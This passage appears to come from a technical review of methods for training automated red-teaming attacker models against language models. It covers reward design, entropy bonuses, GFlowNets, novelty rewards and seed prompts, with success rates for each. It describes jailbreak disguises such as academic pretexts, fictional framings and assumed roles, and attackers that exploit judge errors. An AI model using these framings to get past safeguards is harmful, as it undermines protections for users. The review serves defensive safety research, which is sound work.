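In *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model*, a team at NVIDIA put a goal and a tactic in each seed. They chose 15 broad goals from garak, an open-source tool for finding weaknesses in language models. The goals ranged from profanity to Windows 10 product keys. A large model suggested specific examples of each goal and ways to disguise a request, such as claiming an academic purpose. Combining the examples and disguises gave 36,220 training prompts for the attacker, the much smaller Qwen3-8B.

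The attacker succeeded on 85 percent of unseen prompts for these goals, up from 34 percent before training. On goals outside the training set, such as getting the target to write malware, it succeeded 29 percent of the time, up from 21. Another version reached 38 percent on those goals.

The trained attackers' successful attacks were on average only slightly less diverse than the untrained model's. The team trained attackers against three targets, and the more successful attackers also wrote more diverse attacks. The opposite happened within Tava's runs.

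Part of this contrast comes from how variety was measured. The NVIDIA team compared successful attacks that shared a broad goal, and most of those came from different seeds, with different examples and disguises. A weak attacker might succeed only when its seed suggests an academic disguise, while a strong one succeeds with every disguise. The strong attacker's successes would then be more varied, even if each attacker always wrote the same text for a given seed. A red team would still learn about more weaknesses from the strong attacker. But the trend doesn't show that training made the attacker more inventive, and with three trained attackers it could also be chance.

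The seeds may also explain some of the repetition. Tava's seeds contained no tactics, so the attacker could use the same one for every request, while each NVIDIA seed suggested a particular disguise.

The NVIDIA reward didn't check whether an attack used its assigned disguise, because the judge's five yes-or-no questions covered only the broad goal. According to the team, the attacks were still likely to use the suggested disguise. One reason may be that the required format makes the attacker copy out the goal, the specific example and the disguise before writing the attack. A language model chooses each word based on the words before it, so a disguise it has just copied should influence the attack. The team didn't test the format's effect or count how many attacks kept their disguise.

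An earlier experiment by the same team suggests that including a tactic in the seed does little to prevent repetition when the judge is easy to satisfy. The team trained a separate attacker for each goal, again with specific examples and disguises in the malware seeds, but this time the reward came from garak's own detectors. The malware detector only checked whether the reply contained code, and the attacker learned to make a vague request for a script with some security purpose, whatever kind of program its seed described. In other cases, attackers could learn to copy an example from their instructions.

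The researchers found no significant cases of this in the version with 15 goals. They credit its detailed prompts and varied judges, which is reasonable, but the number of goals and the kind of judge changed together, so either could have made the difference.

### What separates the cases

| Attacker | Seeds | What the reward checked, besides format | Target | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-RedTeam, fixed target | About 13,000 requests | General success and the seed's label | Fixed | One main tactic, few subjects |
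| Self-RedTeam, self-play | The same | The same | Improved throughout | Four or five tactics |
| AdvGRPO | AdvBench requests | Success on the request, faithfulness, one strategy | Fixed | Kept to its requests, one main framing |
| Three-run reproduction | 96 requests per run | Success | Retrained after every second update | 37 to 39 percent less spread per request |
| General-purpose attacker | 36,220 prompts with goals and tactics | Success on the broad goal | Fixed | Slightly less diverse across seeds |

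The number of seeds explains very little of the repetition. The attacker with 13,000 seed requests ended up with about as few tactics as the narrowest of the attackers with 96. More requests give an attacker more subjects for the same story, but don't make the story less effective.

The anchor explains fairly well whether each attacker kept its goals. The attacker that only had to keep a label drifted to a few subjects, while AdvGRPO's attacker, which lost nearly all its prompt reward if it strayed from the request, kept to its goals. Neither check gave more reward for a second tactic than for repeating the first, and both attackers came to rely on fiction or invented scenarios.

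It's less clear when an adapting target keeps tactics varied. Self-RedTeam's self-play kept them varied with private reasoning but not without it. Tava's attackers narrowed their tactics even though the target kept changing, but that target was retrained only lightly, while Self-RedTeam's learned throughout training. Faster adaptation might explain Self-RedTeam's better result, but the two systems also differ in their algorithm, their seeds and whether attacker and target share a network.

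None of these studies compared the same attacker trained with and without seeds under otherwise equal conditions, and it seems no other published experiment has. The closest is the ablation by Beutel and colleagues, in which a similarity reward made the attacks much more diverse, but it tested how the reward used the seeds and had no unseeded attacker. The best evidence for the effect of seeds themselves is therefore indirect. Unseeded attackers, such as the one that asked about invisibility, produced a very narrow range of attacks, but they also differed from the seeded ones in their models, judges and targets.

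A direct test would need at least three attackers, because a seed-specific judge can't be used without seeds. The first would get one fixed instruction and a general judge, the second would get seeds and the same general judge, and the third would get seeds and a judge for each seed. Comparing the first two would show the effect of the seeds, and comparing the last two would show the effect of the seed-specific judges. A fourth attacker, with a tactic written into each seed, would test the NVIDIA team's approach. The researchers would have to train each attacker several times and compare them at similar success rates. They would also have to count goals and tactics separately, since an attacker can keep every goal it was given and still write the same thriller for all of them.

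## Do entropy bonuses or sampling in proportion to reward keep more attacks alive?

An attacker usually gets no extra reward for finding a second way to reach the same goal, and seeds don't change that. Some researchers have changed the training objective instead. An entropy bonus rewards an attacker for being less predictable. A generative flow network, or GFlowNet, is trained to write each attack with a probability proportional to its reward, rather than to maximize reward.

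### Why less predictable words can still carry one tactic

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position $t$ it gives every token $v$ in its vocabulary a probability $p_t(v)$. The entropy of that position is

$$H_t = -\sum_v p_t(v) \ln p_t(v)$$

This is the formula used earlier for tactics, applied to the next token. With natural logarithms, entropy is measured in nats. An entropy of 0 means the model is certain of the next token, and an entropy of 1 nat means it is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among 2.7 equally likely tokens.

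An entropy bonus adds a multiple $\alpha$ of the entropy to the training objective. If the bonus covers the whole text and the objective also has a KL penalty of strength $\beta$, the best attacker for a seed becomes

$$\pi^*(y \mid s) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid s)^{\beta/(\alpha+\beta)}\; e^{\,r(s,y)/(\alpha+\beta)}$$

The second factor increases variety. In the earlier example, two equally common tactics succeeded 80 and 60 percent of the time, and at $\beta = 0.05$ the best attacker used the better tactic for 98 percent of its attacks. A bonus of $\alpha = 0.15$ lowers that share to 73 percent.

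With these numbers, the first factor's exponent is 1/4, so a sentence that is a million times less likely than another under the starting model ends up only about 32 times less likely. Nonsensical sentences vastly outnumber sensible ones, so a strong bonus can fill the attacker's output with gibberish.

Even a bonus that avoids gibberish may do little to keep tactics varied, because the choice of tactic accounts for very little of a text's entropy. Suppose an attacker writes 100 tokens with 1 nat of entropy each. If it uses ten tactics equally often, they contribute only $\ln 10 \approx 2.3$ of the 100 nats. The attacker could drop nine of the ten and make up the loss by adding 0.023 nats per token to its wording. Swapping synonyms rarely makes an attack fail, but a weaker tactic fails more often, so training will usually raise entropy by varying the wording.

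### AdvGRPO with and without a bonus

Bullwinkel and colleagues tried to avoid this problem by applying their bonus only to the first five tokens, where an attack's framing begins to show. They also varied the bonus's coefficient, which is 0.01 when the average reward is at least 0.8 and rises toward a set maximum as the reward falls, so the attacker explores more when it earns less reward. With a maximum of 0.1 and an average reward of 0.4, the coefficient is 0.055. The bonus switches off when the average entropy reaches 2 nats.

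The usable range was narrow. A maximum coefficient of 0.1 kept entropy moderate, but at 0.15 the bonus outweighed the reward and the attacker wrote incoherent text. The adaptive rule may have made this worse, since incoherent attacks earn less reward and a lower reward raises the coefficient.

They also tested on-policy entropy-flow optimization, or OPEFO, which another group had developed to avoid this tuning. OPEFO estimates whether each token's update will raise or lower entropy. It then strengthens one set of updates and weakens the other until their effects on entropy cancel.

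The team trained three attackers for 200 steps against GPT-4.1, changing only the entropy method. Each attacker then wrote eight attacks for every AdvBench request in the test set, so the embedding distances below measure how much attacks from the same seed differ.

| | No entropy method | Adaptive bonus (maximum 0.1) | OPEFO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final token entropy (nats) | 1.02 | 1.60 | 1.17 |
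| Attack success rate | 83.9% | 73.4% | 83.8% |
| Self-BLEU (lower is more varied) | 0.42 | 0.30 | 0.38 |
| Mean embedding distance | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.30 |

The entropy bonus raised token entropy by more than half, equivalent to choosing among 5 equally likely tokens instead of 2.8. The distance between attacks on the same request rose by only 0.04, and the success rate fell by ten points. Part of the increase in distance may come from the extra failures, because failed attacks tend to differ more from one another than successful ones do, as they did in Tava's runs. With only one attacker per method, some of the ten-point drop may be due to chance.

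OPEFO changed almost nothing. Its correction never exceeded about 12 percent, because the updates that raised entropy and those that lowered it were already nearly in balance. The attacker trained with OPEFO began with a token entropy of 0.89 nats. If the attacker without an entropy method started at about the same level, its token entropy rose slightly, to 1.02, while its attacks settled on thrillers and crime novels. That would be a very clear case of tactics narrowing while word choice stayed varied. But it doesn't fit the team's plot of training without a bonus, where entropy falls steadily, so the runs or the measurements must have differed in some way.

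The team concludes from the sampled attacks that the collapse happens at the level of strategy. They suggest rewarding differences in strategy or naming a strategy in the attacker's instructions. The second option amounts to putting the strategy in the seed prompt.

I think the conclusion is right for this system, though they tried only one kind of bonus on one attacker. A bonus on the first five tokens can change the attacker's pretext from a novel to a documentary, but the attacker is still rewarded for presenting the request as harmless background material.

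### How a GFlowNet attacker learns

A GFlowNet's training target is

$$\pi(x) = \frac{R(x)}{Z}$$

where $R(x)$ is a positive reward for attack $x$ and $Z$ is the sum of the rewards of all possible attacks. Nobody can add up the rewards of every possible text, so training learns an estimate $Z_\theta$ along with the attacker. The usual method, trajectory balance, minimizes

$$L(x) = \bigl(\ln Z_\theta + \ln \pi(x) - \ln R(x)\bigr)^2$$

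Suppose there are only two attacks, A with a reward of 0.8 and B with a reward of 0.6, so $Z = 1.4$. The attacker currently writes A 90 percent of the time. The expression inside the brackets is $\ln(1.4 \times 0.9 / 0.8) = +0.45$ for A and $\ln(1.4 \times 0.1 / 0.6) = -1.46$ for B. Training therefore makes A rarer, even though A earns more reward, and B more common, until the attacker writes A 57 percent of the time and B 43 percent. An algorithm that only maximizes reward would keep moving toward 100 percent A.

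Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Diverse Attacks on Large Language Models for Robust Red-Teaming*, brought this method to red teaming. Their reward isn't simply the judge's score:

$$R(x) = \exp\!\left(\frac{1}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_y\bigl[\ln p_{\text{judge}}(x,y)\bigr]\right) \cdot \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(x)^{1/\gamma}$$

Here $y$ is the target's reply, $p_{\text{judge}}$ is the judge's probability that the reply is harmful, and the last factor favors natural text. The team sets $\beta = 0.1$ and $\gamma = 1$. If an attack always gets the same score, the first factor is that score raised to the tenth power, so the sampling is much less even than it would be in proportion to the score itself.

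With $\gamma = 1$, the formula also has the form of the best attacker under a KL penalty when the reward is the logarithm of the judge's score. So a GFlowNet's target isn't inherently more varied than the target of ordinary reinforcement learning with a KL penalty. The difference in variety has to come from how training approaches the target.

With GFlowNet training, the attacker can learn from attacks it would no longer write. About half of the training attacks come from a replay buffer, a store of earlier attempts, and the attacker writes the rest with varying amounts of randomness. A rare attack that worked once can therefore keep influencing the attacker. Under GRPO, a tactic gets no reward on a seed if it doesn't appear in the group of attacks sampled for that seed.

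Averaging the logarithms of the scores penalizes attacks whose scores vary between replies, and the tenth power magnifies that penalty. Suppose half of an attack's replies score 0.99 and the other half 0.01. Their average is 0.5, but averaging the logarithms gives the equivalent of a steady 0.1. After the tenth power, this attack's reward is about ten million times smaller than that of an attack that scores 0.5 every time. The attacker will almost never write it, although developers would want to know about a weakness that appears in half of all replies.

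### A second stage that treats successes equally

The team found the first stage hard to tune. A small $\beta$ produced attacks that worked but were too similar, while a large $\beta$ produced varied attacks that often failed. The factor that rewards natural text caused a similar problem. The judge scored three sample attacks almost equally, but the starting model gave them such different probabilities that one attack's total reward was about $10^{25}$ times another's.

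They therefore added a second stage. It collects the first-stage attacks that scored above 0.7 and were reasonably natural, then resets the attacker to its state before the first stage and trains it to imitate them, giving each attack equal weight. The table shows the shares of three equally natural attacks under each approach, assuming the search finds all three.

| Judge's score | Maximizing reward | Proportional to the score | First stage ($\beta = 0.1$) | Second stage |
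|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 100% | 40% | 84% | 50% |
| 0.80 | 0% | 34% | 15% | 50% |
| 0.60 | 0% | 26% | 1% | 0% |

The second stage drops attacks that don't pass the threshold and restores an even mix among the rest. It added two hours to 42 hours of training against Llama-2-7b-chat.

The attacker was GPT-2, a very small model with 124 million parameters, which the team first trained on 3,003 existing harmful prompts. It didn't start each attack from a seed prompt. The next table gives the success rates of attackers trained against Gemma-2b-it, and of the same attacks against Llama-3-8b-instruct, which wasn't used in their training.

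| Attacker | Gemma-2b-it | Llama-3-8b-instruct |
|---|---|---|
| Plain reinforcement learning | 98.5% | 0% |
| Reinforcement learning with a novelty reward | 0% | 0% |
| GFlowNet, first stage only | 11.6% | 6.2% |
| GFlowNet, both stages | 85.2% | 30.0% |

The plain attacker wrote almost the same prompt every time. That prompt never worked on nine of ten unseen targets but worked 91 percent of the time on the tenth. The two-stage attacker succeeded in 23 to 77 percent of attempts against the same ten targets, which suggests that its variety helped.

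The first stage alone did worse than showing GPT-2 five examples and asking for another. That simpler method succeeded on 18 percent of attempts according to the main text and 27 percent according to the appendix. The first stage did much better against GPT-2 and Dolly-v2-7b, targets without safety training. The team suspects that successes against a safety-trained target are too rare to guide the first stage. So the second stage was essential, and sampling in proportion to reward was mainly a way to collect material for it.

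The novelty reward probably scored zero because it suited this set-up badly, since Kwon and colleagues later got a 37 percent success rate with it against another target.

Any attacker that samples in proportion to a judge's score will sample a prompt more often when the judge mistakenly scores it high. When Lee and colleagues used a hate-speech classifier as the judge, the attacker learned to write requests that the target refused but the classifier scored between 0.72 and 0.96. A second judge scored the same exchanges at 0.02 or less. Attackers trained with plain reinforcement learning or the novelty reward had the same problem.

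### How Stable-GFlowNet finds more attacks

Trajectory balance works only if the estimate of $Z$ is about right. In the two-attack example, suppose the estimate is 0.7 instead of 1.4. The error for attack A is then $\ln(0.7 \times 0.9/0.8) = -0.24$, so the update makes A more common, even though the attacker already writes it too often. Kwon and colleagues blame bad estimates of $Z$ for much of the collapse in GFlowNet attackers.

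Their Stable-GFlowNet compares attacks in pairs:

$$L(y_1, y_2) = \left[\ln \frac{\pi(y_1)}{\pi(y_2)} - \ln \frac{R(y_1)}{R(y_2)}\right]^2$$

$Z$ cancels because both attacks would be divided by it. In the example, the first logarithm is $\ln 9 = 2.20$ and the second is $\ln(0.8/0.6) = 0.29$. Training reduces the gap between them without a value for $Z$, and the team proves that the best attacker is the same as before.

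They also made training ignore pairs with similar rewards, because noise in the target's replies and the judge's scores could easily explain such small differences. They replaced the factor for natural text with a pass-or-fail filter that sets the reward to zero if the average probability of an attack's seven least probable tokens is too low.

The attacker and the target were both versions of Qwen2.5-1.5B, and each method made 1,024 attempts in each of three runs. An earlier GFlowNet attacker succeeded on 93.8 percent of attempts but produced only about 18 distinct attacks by the team's embedding-based count. Stable-GFlowNet produced 134 distinct attacks with a success rate of 92.6 percent.

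A separate series of tests shows where the improvement came from.

| Training set-up | Distinct successful attacks |
|---|---|
| Trajectory balance, judge's score alone | 0 |
| With the starting model's probability as a factor | 14 |
| With the pass-or-fail filter instead | 67 |
| Pairwise loss added | 108 |
| Similar pairs ignored as well | 121 |

The filter made the largest difference. With the old factor still in place, the pairwise loss raised the count only from 14 to 20. Comparing each attack with the average of its batch, which also removes the need for $Z$, did about as well as comparing pairs (106 versus 108). The pairwise form helps mainly because it makes it possible to leave uninformative pairs out of training.

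This result also complicates the finding by Perez and colleagues that a KL penalty preserved variety in their experiments. The penalty keeps the attacker near its starting model, which prevents collapse onto one attack. But it also keeps the attacker close to what that model already tends to write, whereas a filter only requires the text to be readable.

However, the sevenfold increase may overstate the progress since Lee and colleagues. Kwon and colleagues describe the earlier attacker as using trajectory balance with a replay buffer, but they don't mention the second stage, which had produced most of the improvement for Lee's team.

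Other measures show a smaller gain. The mean distance between Stable-GFlowNet's attacks was 0.48, above the earlier GFlowNet's 0.33 but below the 0.72 for a model that had only seen examples. The distinct attacks must therefore be fairly close together, or a few large groups must dominate the average. Counting distinct successes also favors methods that succeed often. Jailbreak-R1, a larger attacker that hadn't trained on this target, had only 79 successes in one count, but 78 were distinct.

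The result does hold up with a different safety classifier. When the team rescored the attacks with ShieldGemma-9B, Stable-GFlowNet still succeeded on 93.6 percent of attempts and had 107 distinct attacks.

Stable-GFlowNet's attacks covered seven of the judge's harm categories, up from four for the earlier GFlowNet. Violent crime was the most common, and none of the methods found an attack that the judge classed as a sex crime. Stable-GFlowNet used one fixed instruction for every attempt, so the developers could not direct it to the missing category. Seeds would have let them ensure that it attempted such attacks, even if none succeeded.

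### Hardening the target between rounds

In *Active Attacks*, Yun, St-Charles and colleagues (2025) argue that GFlowNet attackers still concentrate on weaknesses that are easy to find. To remove those weaknesses during training, they fine-tune the target to refuse the attacks collected so far. They do this after every 1,000 of the 5,000 training steps, except at the end, and each time they also return the attacker to its starting state and empty its replay buffer. Finally, they train one attacker to imitate the successful attacks from all rounds. The extra fine-tuning added about 6 percent to the training time.

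Tava's attackers narrowed even though the target was retrained, but each retraining took only about 12 small steps, compared with 200 large ones in Active Attacks. Tava's attackers also kept what they had learned from one round to the next. In Active Attacks, the attacker can narrow within every round and still produce a varied final collection, as long as each round narrows onto different attacks. Diversity rose from round to round and leveled off after five. Active Attacks made the target harder to attack and reset the attacker at the same time, so we can't tell how much each change contributed.

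To measure coverage, the team had the judge assign each attack to one of 11 harm categories. The sample attacks from the ordinary GFlowNet all fell into one category, privacy, and most were questions about how to find out where somebody lives. The samples from Active Attacks covered six categories. The gain in embedding distance was smaller. In a test with a different judge, the mean distance rose from 0.47 to 0.53, with an error bar of 0.06 on the second figure.

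The attacks could be at most 20 tokens long, which leaves little room for a fictional scenario or an assumed role. The added variety was therefore mainly in the attacks' goals, and seeds can supply goals directly.

### What the rise from 0.07 to 31.28 percent measures

The team's main result is an improvement in "cross-attack success rates" against GFlowNets from 0.07 to 31.28 percent, a gain of more than 400 times. The two figures come from different match-ups, so they don't compare one attacker before and after an improvement.

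The team fine-tuned one copy of the target to refuse 1,024 attacks from the ordinary GFlowNet, and 31.28 percent of the attacks from Active Attacks still succeeded against it. They fine-tuned another copy to refuse the Active Attacks prompts, and 0.07 percent of the GFlowNet's attacks succeeded. They repeated this for four targets, with three runs each.

| Target | Active Attacks against the GFlowNet-trained defense | GFlowNet against the Active Attacks-trained defense | Ratio |
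|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 31.28% ± 25.5 | 0.07% | about 450 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 23.80% ± 7.2 | 0% | undefined |
| Gemma-3-4B | 26.17% ± 37.0 | 0.65% | 40 |
| Mistral-7B | 31.32% ± 19.4 | 0.26% | 120 |

The first column of results is fairly similar for all four targets, but the ratio ranges from 40 to infinity because it depends almost entirely on its tiny denominator. If each run used 1,024 attacks, 0.07 percent is about two successes out of 3,072. One more success would have lowered the ratio to about 320, and one fewer would have raised it to about 960.

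Between a quarter and a third of the new attacks got past a defense built on the old ones, while almost none of the old attacks got past a defense built on the new ones. The difference is in the same direction for every target, so it's unlikely to be chance, but the large error bars make its size very uncertain.

Before any fine-tuning, 77 percent of the Active Attacks prompts and 91 percent of the GFlowNet's succeeded against Qwen2.5-1.5B. Training the model on the GFlowNet's attacks therefore blocked more than half of the Active Attacks prompts that had worked, which the ratio doesn't show.

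The test also measures more than diversity. Active Attacks trained its attackers against hardened targets, so they may have learned prompts that are harder to block, regardless of how varied those prompts are. If the GFlowNet's attacks were mostly about privacy, a target trained to refuse them would have learned little about refusing hateful requests. Seeds covering both subjects might have closed much of that gap without any change to the training method.

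### Could these methods use seeds?

AdvGRPO combined entropy methods with seeds, so its result applies directly to variety among attacks that start from the same seed. The GFlowNet studies and Active Attacks did not give their attackers a separate goal for each attempt. Their methods don't rule out such goals, and Lee and colleagues suggest a version in which the attacker writes an ending for a given harmful request.

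A seeded GFlowNet would aim for $\pi(x \mid s) = R(s,x)/Z(s)$, where each seed has its own sum $Z(s)$. Trajectory balance would then have to estimate thousands of these sums instead of one, with very few successes to learn from on hard seeds. The pairwise loss from Kwon and colleagues would avoid this if both attacks in a pair came from the same seed, because $Z(s)$ would cancel. The developers would choose the goals, and sampling in proportion to reward would affect only how the attacker pursues each one.

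Even then, the attacker might not use its tactics evenly, because a GFlowNet assigns probability to individual texts without grouping them by tactic. If a fictional framing has 1,000 working versions for some seed and an assumed role has 10, all equally natural and successful, the attacker will use the fictional framing 99 percent of the time. The second stage has the same bias because it counts every collected text equally. Developers could correct for this by labeling attacks by tactic and keeping an equal number of each.

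Active Attacks would be easier to adapt, since it works with any training method, and Yun and colleagues applied it to plain reinforcement learning and to a novelty reward. With seeds, each round would pursue the same goals against a target that had learned to refuse the previous round's attacks. If the target learned to recognize the tactic, the next attacker would need a new one. But the target might instead learn to refuse the goals however they were phrased, leaving the attacker too few successes to learn from. The closest test is Self-RedTeam's self-play, but a single model plays both attacker and target, so resetting the attacker would also erase what the target had learned.

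## Do rewards for novelty work better than seeds?

A novelty reward makes an attack worth less if the attacker has already written it, which neither an entropy bonus nor a GFlowNet does. In *Curiosity-driven Red-teaming for Large Language Models*, Hong, Shenfeld and colleagues (2024) took the idea from research on exploration, in which a learner earns extra reward for reaching new situations.

### The curiosity reward, term by term

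They train the attacker to maximize

$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[R(y) - \beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) - \lambda_E \ln \pi(x \mid z) + \lambda_W B_{\text{words}}(x) + \lambda_C B_{\text{embed}}(x)\bigr]$$

where $z$ is the text the attacker reads, $x$ is its attack and $y$ is the target's reply. $R(y)$ is the success reward, here a classifier's estimate of how likely the reply is to be toxic. The KL penalty works as before. The term with $\lambda_E$ is the entropy bonus. At the team's weight of 0.01, an attack with a probability of one in a million gains 0.14.

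The last two terms compare the attack with every attack the attacker has written so far in training. $B_{\text{words}}$ is minus the attack's Self-BLEU score against them, summed over word sequences of several lengths, and $B_{\text{embed}}$ is minus its cosine similarity to them. Both have a weight of 1, like the success reward. An attacker that chooses at random between two old attacks still has some entropy, but these two terms give it little reward.

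The attacker was a GPT-2 model with 137 million parameters. It started each attempt by continuing the first four words of a film review or by adding a fourth instruction to a list of three ordinary ones. These texts set no goal, and the reward doesn't depend on how the attack compares with them, so they aren't seeds in the sense used here.

In the film review test, the curiosity attacker drew about as many toxic replies as plain reinforcement learning, and its attacks varied much more in both wording and embeddings. Against two instruction-following targets, it also drew toxic replies more often than plain reinforcement learning did. Hong and colleagues suggest that exploring helped there because successful attacks were harder to find.

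They also tested the terms separately. The entropy bonus alone slightly raised success and embedding diversity but left word diversity unchanged. The word-overlap penalty alone raised both kinds of diversity, and all three terms together raised them the most. No KL weight or sampling temperature they tried did as well.

Another attacker in the comparison received extra reward for variety in the target's replies. It asked nearly the same question in eight of nine printed samples. A target that samples its words at random can answer one question in many ways, so the attacker could earn that reward with little change to its questions.

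The study's most striking result is that the curiosity attacker found 196 prompts that drew toxic replies from Llama-2-7b-chat, which had produced none on an earlier test. This result is weaker than it sounds. If the attacker wrote about 40,000 attacks, as in the other instruction tests, about one in 200 succeeded. Hong and colleagues note that 16 people made 100 attempts and none succeeded, but at one success in 200, a series of 100 attempts would all fail about 60 percent of the time.

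In the four printed examples, the questions are harmless and the replies are muddled refusals. In one, a user asks about being a doctor, and the target replies that a language model can't become one. The classifier gave this reply a 94 percent chance of being toxic. At least some of the 196 prompts therefore seem to have exposed mistakes by the classifier rather than weaknesses in the target.

### Success as a threshold

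The *DiveR-CT* team objects to maximizing the judge's score at all. Developers want to know about a reply that scores 0.83 for harm as much as one that scores 0.96, and chasing the difference leaves the attacker less room to vary. Their attacker maximizes diversity on one condition:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}[\text{diversity terms}] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}[R(y)] \ge d$$

Training enforces the success condition by raising the weight on success while the average score is below $d$ and lowering it while the average is above $d$. The objective also keeps the KL penalty, and a similar condition limits gibberish.

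The condition applies to the average over all attacks, not to each attack. With $d = 0.7$, an attacker can meet it by succeeding completely 70 percent of the time and failing the rest. In practice, $d$ roughly sets the success rate, with settings of 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9 giving rates of 49, 69 and 87 percent.

*DiveR-CT* also changes the embedding reward. The curiosity reward compares an attack with the whole history, so repeating an attack lowers its reward less as the history grows. Suppose an attacker has written 10,000 attacks and finds an unusual one whose average similarity to them is 0.10. If it repeats that attack 100 times, the average rises only to 0.109, so the attack's novelty barely falls. *DiveR-CT* compares an attack with only the 16 most similar past attacks. After 16 repetitions, all 16 are copies, so the attack no longer counts as novel.

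The team then tuned the curiosity attacker's weight on success to compare the two methods at similar success rates. The target was a small GPT-2 model trained to follow instructions.

| Attacker | Success rate | Word diversity | Mean embedding distance | Vendi score (embeddings) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain reinforcement learning | 88.5% | 0.037 | 0.031 | 0.010 |
| Curiosity | 86.8% | 0.570 | 0.360 | 0.076 |
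| DiveR-CT | 86.9% | 0.746 | 0.378 | 0.110 |
| Curiosity | 69.2% | 0.802 | 0.363 | 0.084 |
| DiveR-CT | 68.6% | 0.834 | 0.391 | 0.123 |
| Curiosity | 44.4% | 0.829 | 0.355 | 0.083 |
| DiveR-CT | 48.5% | 0.843 | 0.402 | 0.128 |

Adding a novelty reward produced by far the largest gain, raising the embedding distance from 0.03 to 0.36 with almost no drop in success rate. DiveR-CT's further gain in distance at the highest success rate is within the error bars, though its gain in Vendi score is clearer. Lowering its success rate by nearly 40 points increased the distance by only another 0.02. Adding the 16-neighbor rule to the curiosity attacker closed about two-thirds of the gap in distance at the lowest success rate, which means that much of the improvement doesn't depend on the threshold.

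The threshold matters more when the target is hard to attack. Against Llama-2-7b-chat and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the curiosity attacker's success rate fell sharply. A failed attack still earns its full novelty reward, so when successes are rare and the weight on success is fixed, the attacker can earn a fairly high reward by ignoring success. This may also be why the novelty attacker in the first GFlowNet study never succeeded against a safety-trained target. DiveR-CT avoids the problem by increasing the weight on success until the average recovers.

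Its attacks also held up better when a classifier not used in training scored them. But many of them asked for humor, satire or sarcasm, which suggests that one comic framing recurs across different subjects. And when the team replaced the judge with Llama Guard 2, which recognizes more kinds of harm, attacks related to cybersecurity appeared for the first time. The novelty reward had not led the attacker to that subject while the earlier judge offered little reward for it, but a developer could have written a seed for it.

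### Blocking old attacks and pairing attackers

*Diversity Seeking Techniques for Red-Teaming Large Language Models* (2025) proposes a more direct method called Defender, which withholds the reward for prompts that the attacker has already found, so the attacker has to keep searching for new ones. A second technique, Teamplay, trains two attackers together and adds the KL divergence between them to the reward. Both techniques made existing reinforcement-learned attackers more effective and more varied.

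How much Defender makes an attacker vary its prompts depends on which prompts it counts as the same. If it blocks only exact copies, the attacker can earn the reward again by changing a word. Yun and colleagues get a similar effect by retraining the target, which may also learn to refuse rewordings.

Teamplay has a similar problem. The divergence is large when one attacker writes texts that the other would almost never write. This would happen if one used fiction and the other an assumed role, but also if both told the same story with different opening words. Two attackers that each repeat a single attack can score very well on this reward, even though together they have found only two attacks.

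### New sentences on the same topic

An attack's wording can change a great deal while its request stays the same. To measure differences in topic, Ding, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *RedTopic*, use embeddings from Llama Guard 3, a safety classifier trained to distinguish kinds of harm. They embed each attack together with the target's reply and measure its distance from its nearest neighbors among the successful attacks. On existing jailbreak prompts, different templates on a single topic scored 0.03 to 0.05, while one template applied to many topics scored 0.11 to 0.15.

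They then trained several attackers against GPT-4o and had five judges vote on each reply. The table also includes ASTRAL, an untrained attacker that works from a list of harm categories and jailbreak strategies.

| Attacker | Success rate | Ordinary embedding distance | Topic distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain reinforcement learning | 37.7% | 0.28 | 0.02 |
| Curiosity | 82.4% | 0.45 | 0.01 |
| DiveR-CT | 79.9% | 0.48 | 0.02 |
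| RedTopic | 23.6% | 0.52 | 0.14 |
| ASTRAL | 6.6% | 0.57 | 0.14 |

The two older novelty rewards raised ordinary embedding distance by more than half but did not make the topics more varied. The plain attacker kept writing about hackers, and CALM, a later curiosity method that rewards unfamiliar tokens, kept writing about assassins, with new places and equipment each time.

ASTRAL matched RedTopic's topic distance without training or a novelty reward because it was given a list. RedTopic was trained with a reward designed specifically for topic variety. Its attacks worked more than three times as often as ASTRAL's, so training was still useful.

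RedTopic's advantage also varied with the target. Against a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, CALM had a higher topic distance (0.08, compared with 0.07 for RedTopic), though RedTopic succeeded twice as often. Topic distance largely ignores how an attack is framed, so it can't show whether RedTopic's attacker used many tactics or one.

*CoFiBreak* helps explain why ordinary embedding distance doesn't encourage new tactics. It compared prompts that shared a goal, a tactic or both, using two embedding models and two lists of tactics. Changing the tactic while keeping the goal lowered the average similarity by 0.07 to 0.13, compared with 0.28 to 0.37 for changing the goal while keeping the tactic.

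In the earlier example, a fictional framing succeeds 80 percent of the time and an assumed role succeeds 60 percent of the time. If an attacker has so far used only the fiction, switching to the role would gain it at most about 0.13 in novelty, at a weight of 1, but lose it 0.20 in success. It does better to keep the fiction and change the story's subject. It need not even change the kind of harm, because a new setting also moves the embedding, as it did with the assassins.

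A larger weight on novelty could make switching to a different attack worthwhile, but it would also increase the reward for giving the same attack a new setting. He et al. instead break attacks down into reusable components and reward a successful attack only when the components found so far can't account for it.

### Nonsense and failed runs

Random characters are unlike anything the attacker has written before, so a novelty reward needs something to keep the text readable. In their instruction tests, Hong and colleagues added a penalty based on a gibberish detector. Even so, their attacker often wrote different unfinished sentences that exploited the same fault in one target, Dolly-v2-7B, which tended to continue them instead of answering.

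The rewards are also hard to balance. Hong and colleagues warn that developers may have to retune the novelty weight for each model or task. When Ding and colleagues optimized their rewards separately, the diversity scores outweighed those for harm and readable text, so they combined the scores with a harmonic mean, $2ab/(a+b)$. Like OpenAI's product of rewards, this mean stays low if either score is low.

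NVIDIA's general-purpose attacker shows that the effect of a diversity reward can be unpredictable. Its seeds already contained a goal and a way of disguising the request. In an additional experiment, *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* adds a reward for attacks that differ from a fixed set written by the untrained model, and gives it the same weight as the existing reward.

With Qwen3-8B as the target, the attacker succeeded slightly less often on familiar goals but more often on unfamiliar ones, and its successful attacks were more varied than even the untrained model's. With Gemma-3-12b as the target, the team used the settings that had worked best without the extra reward, and training collapsed, with the attacker hardly ever succeeding even on familiar goals. The team couldn't explain the failure and didn't have the computing power to try other reward weights.

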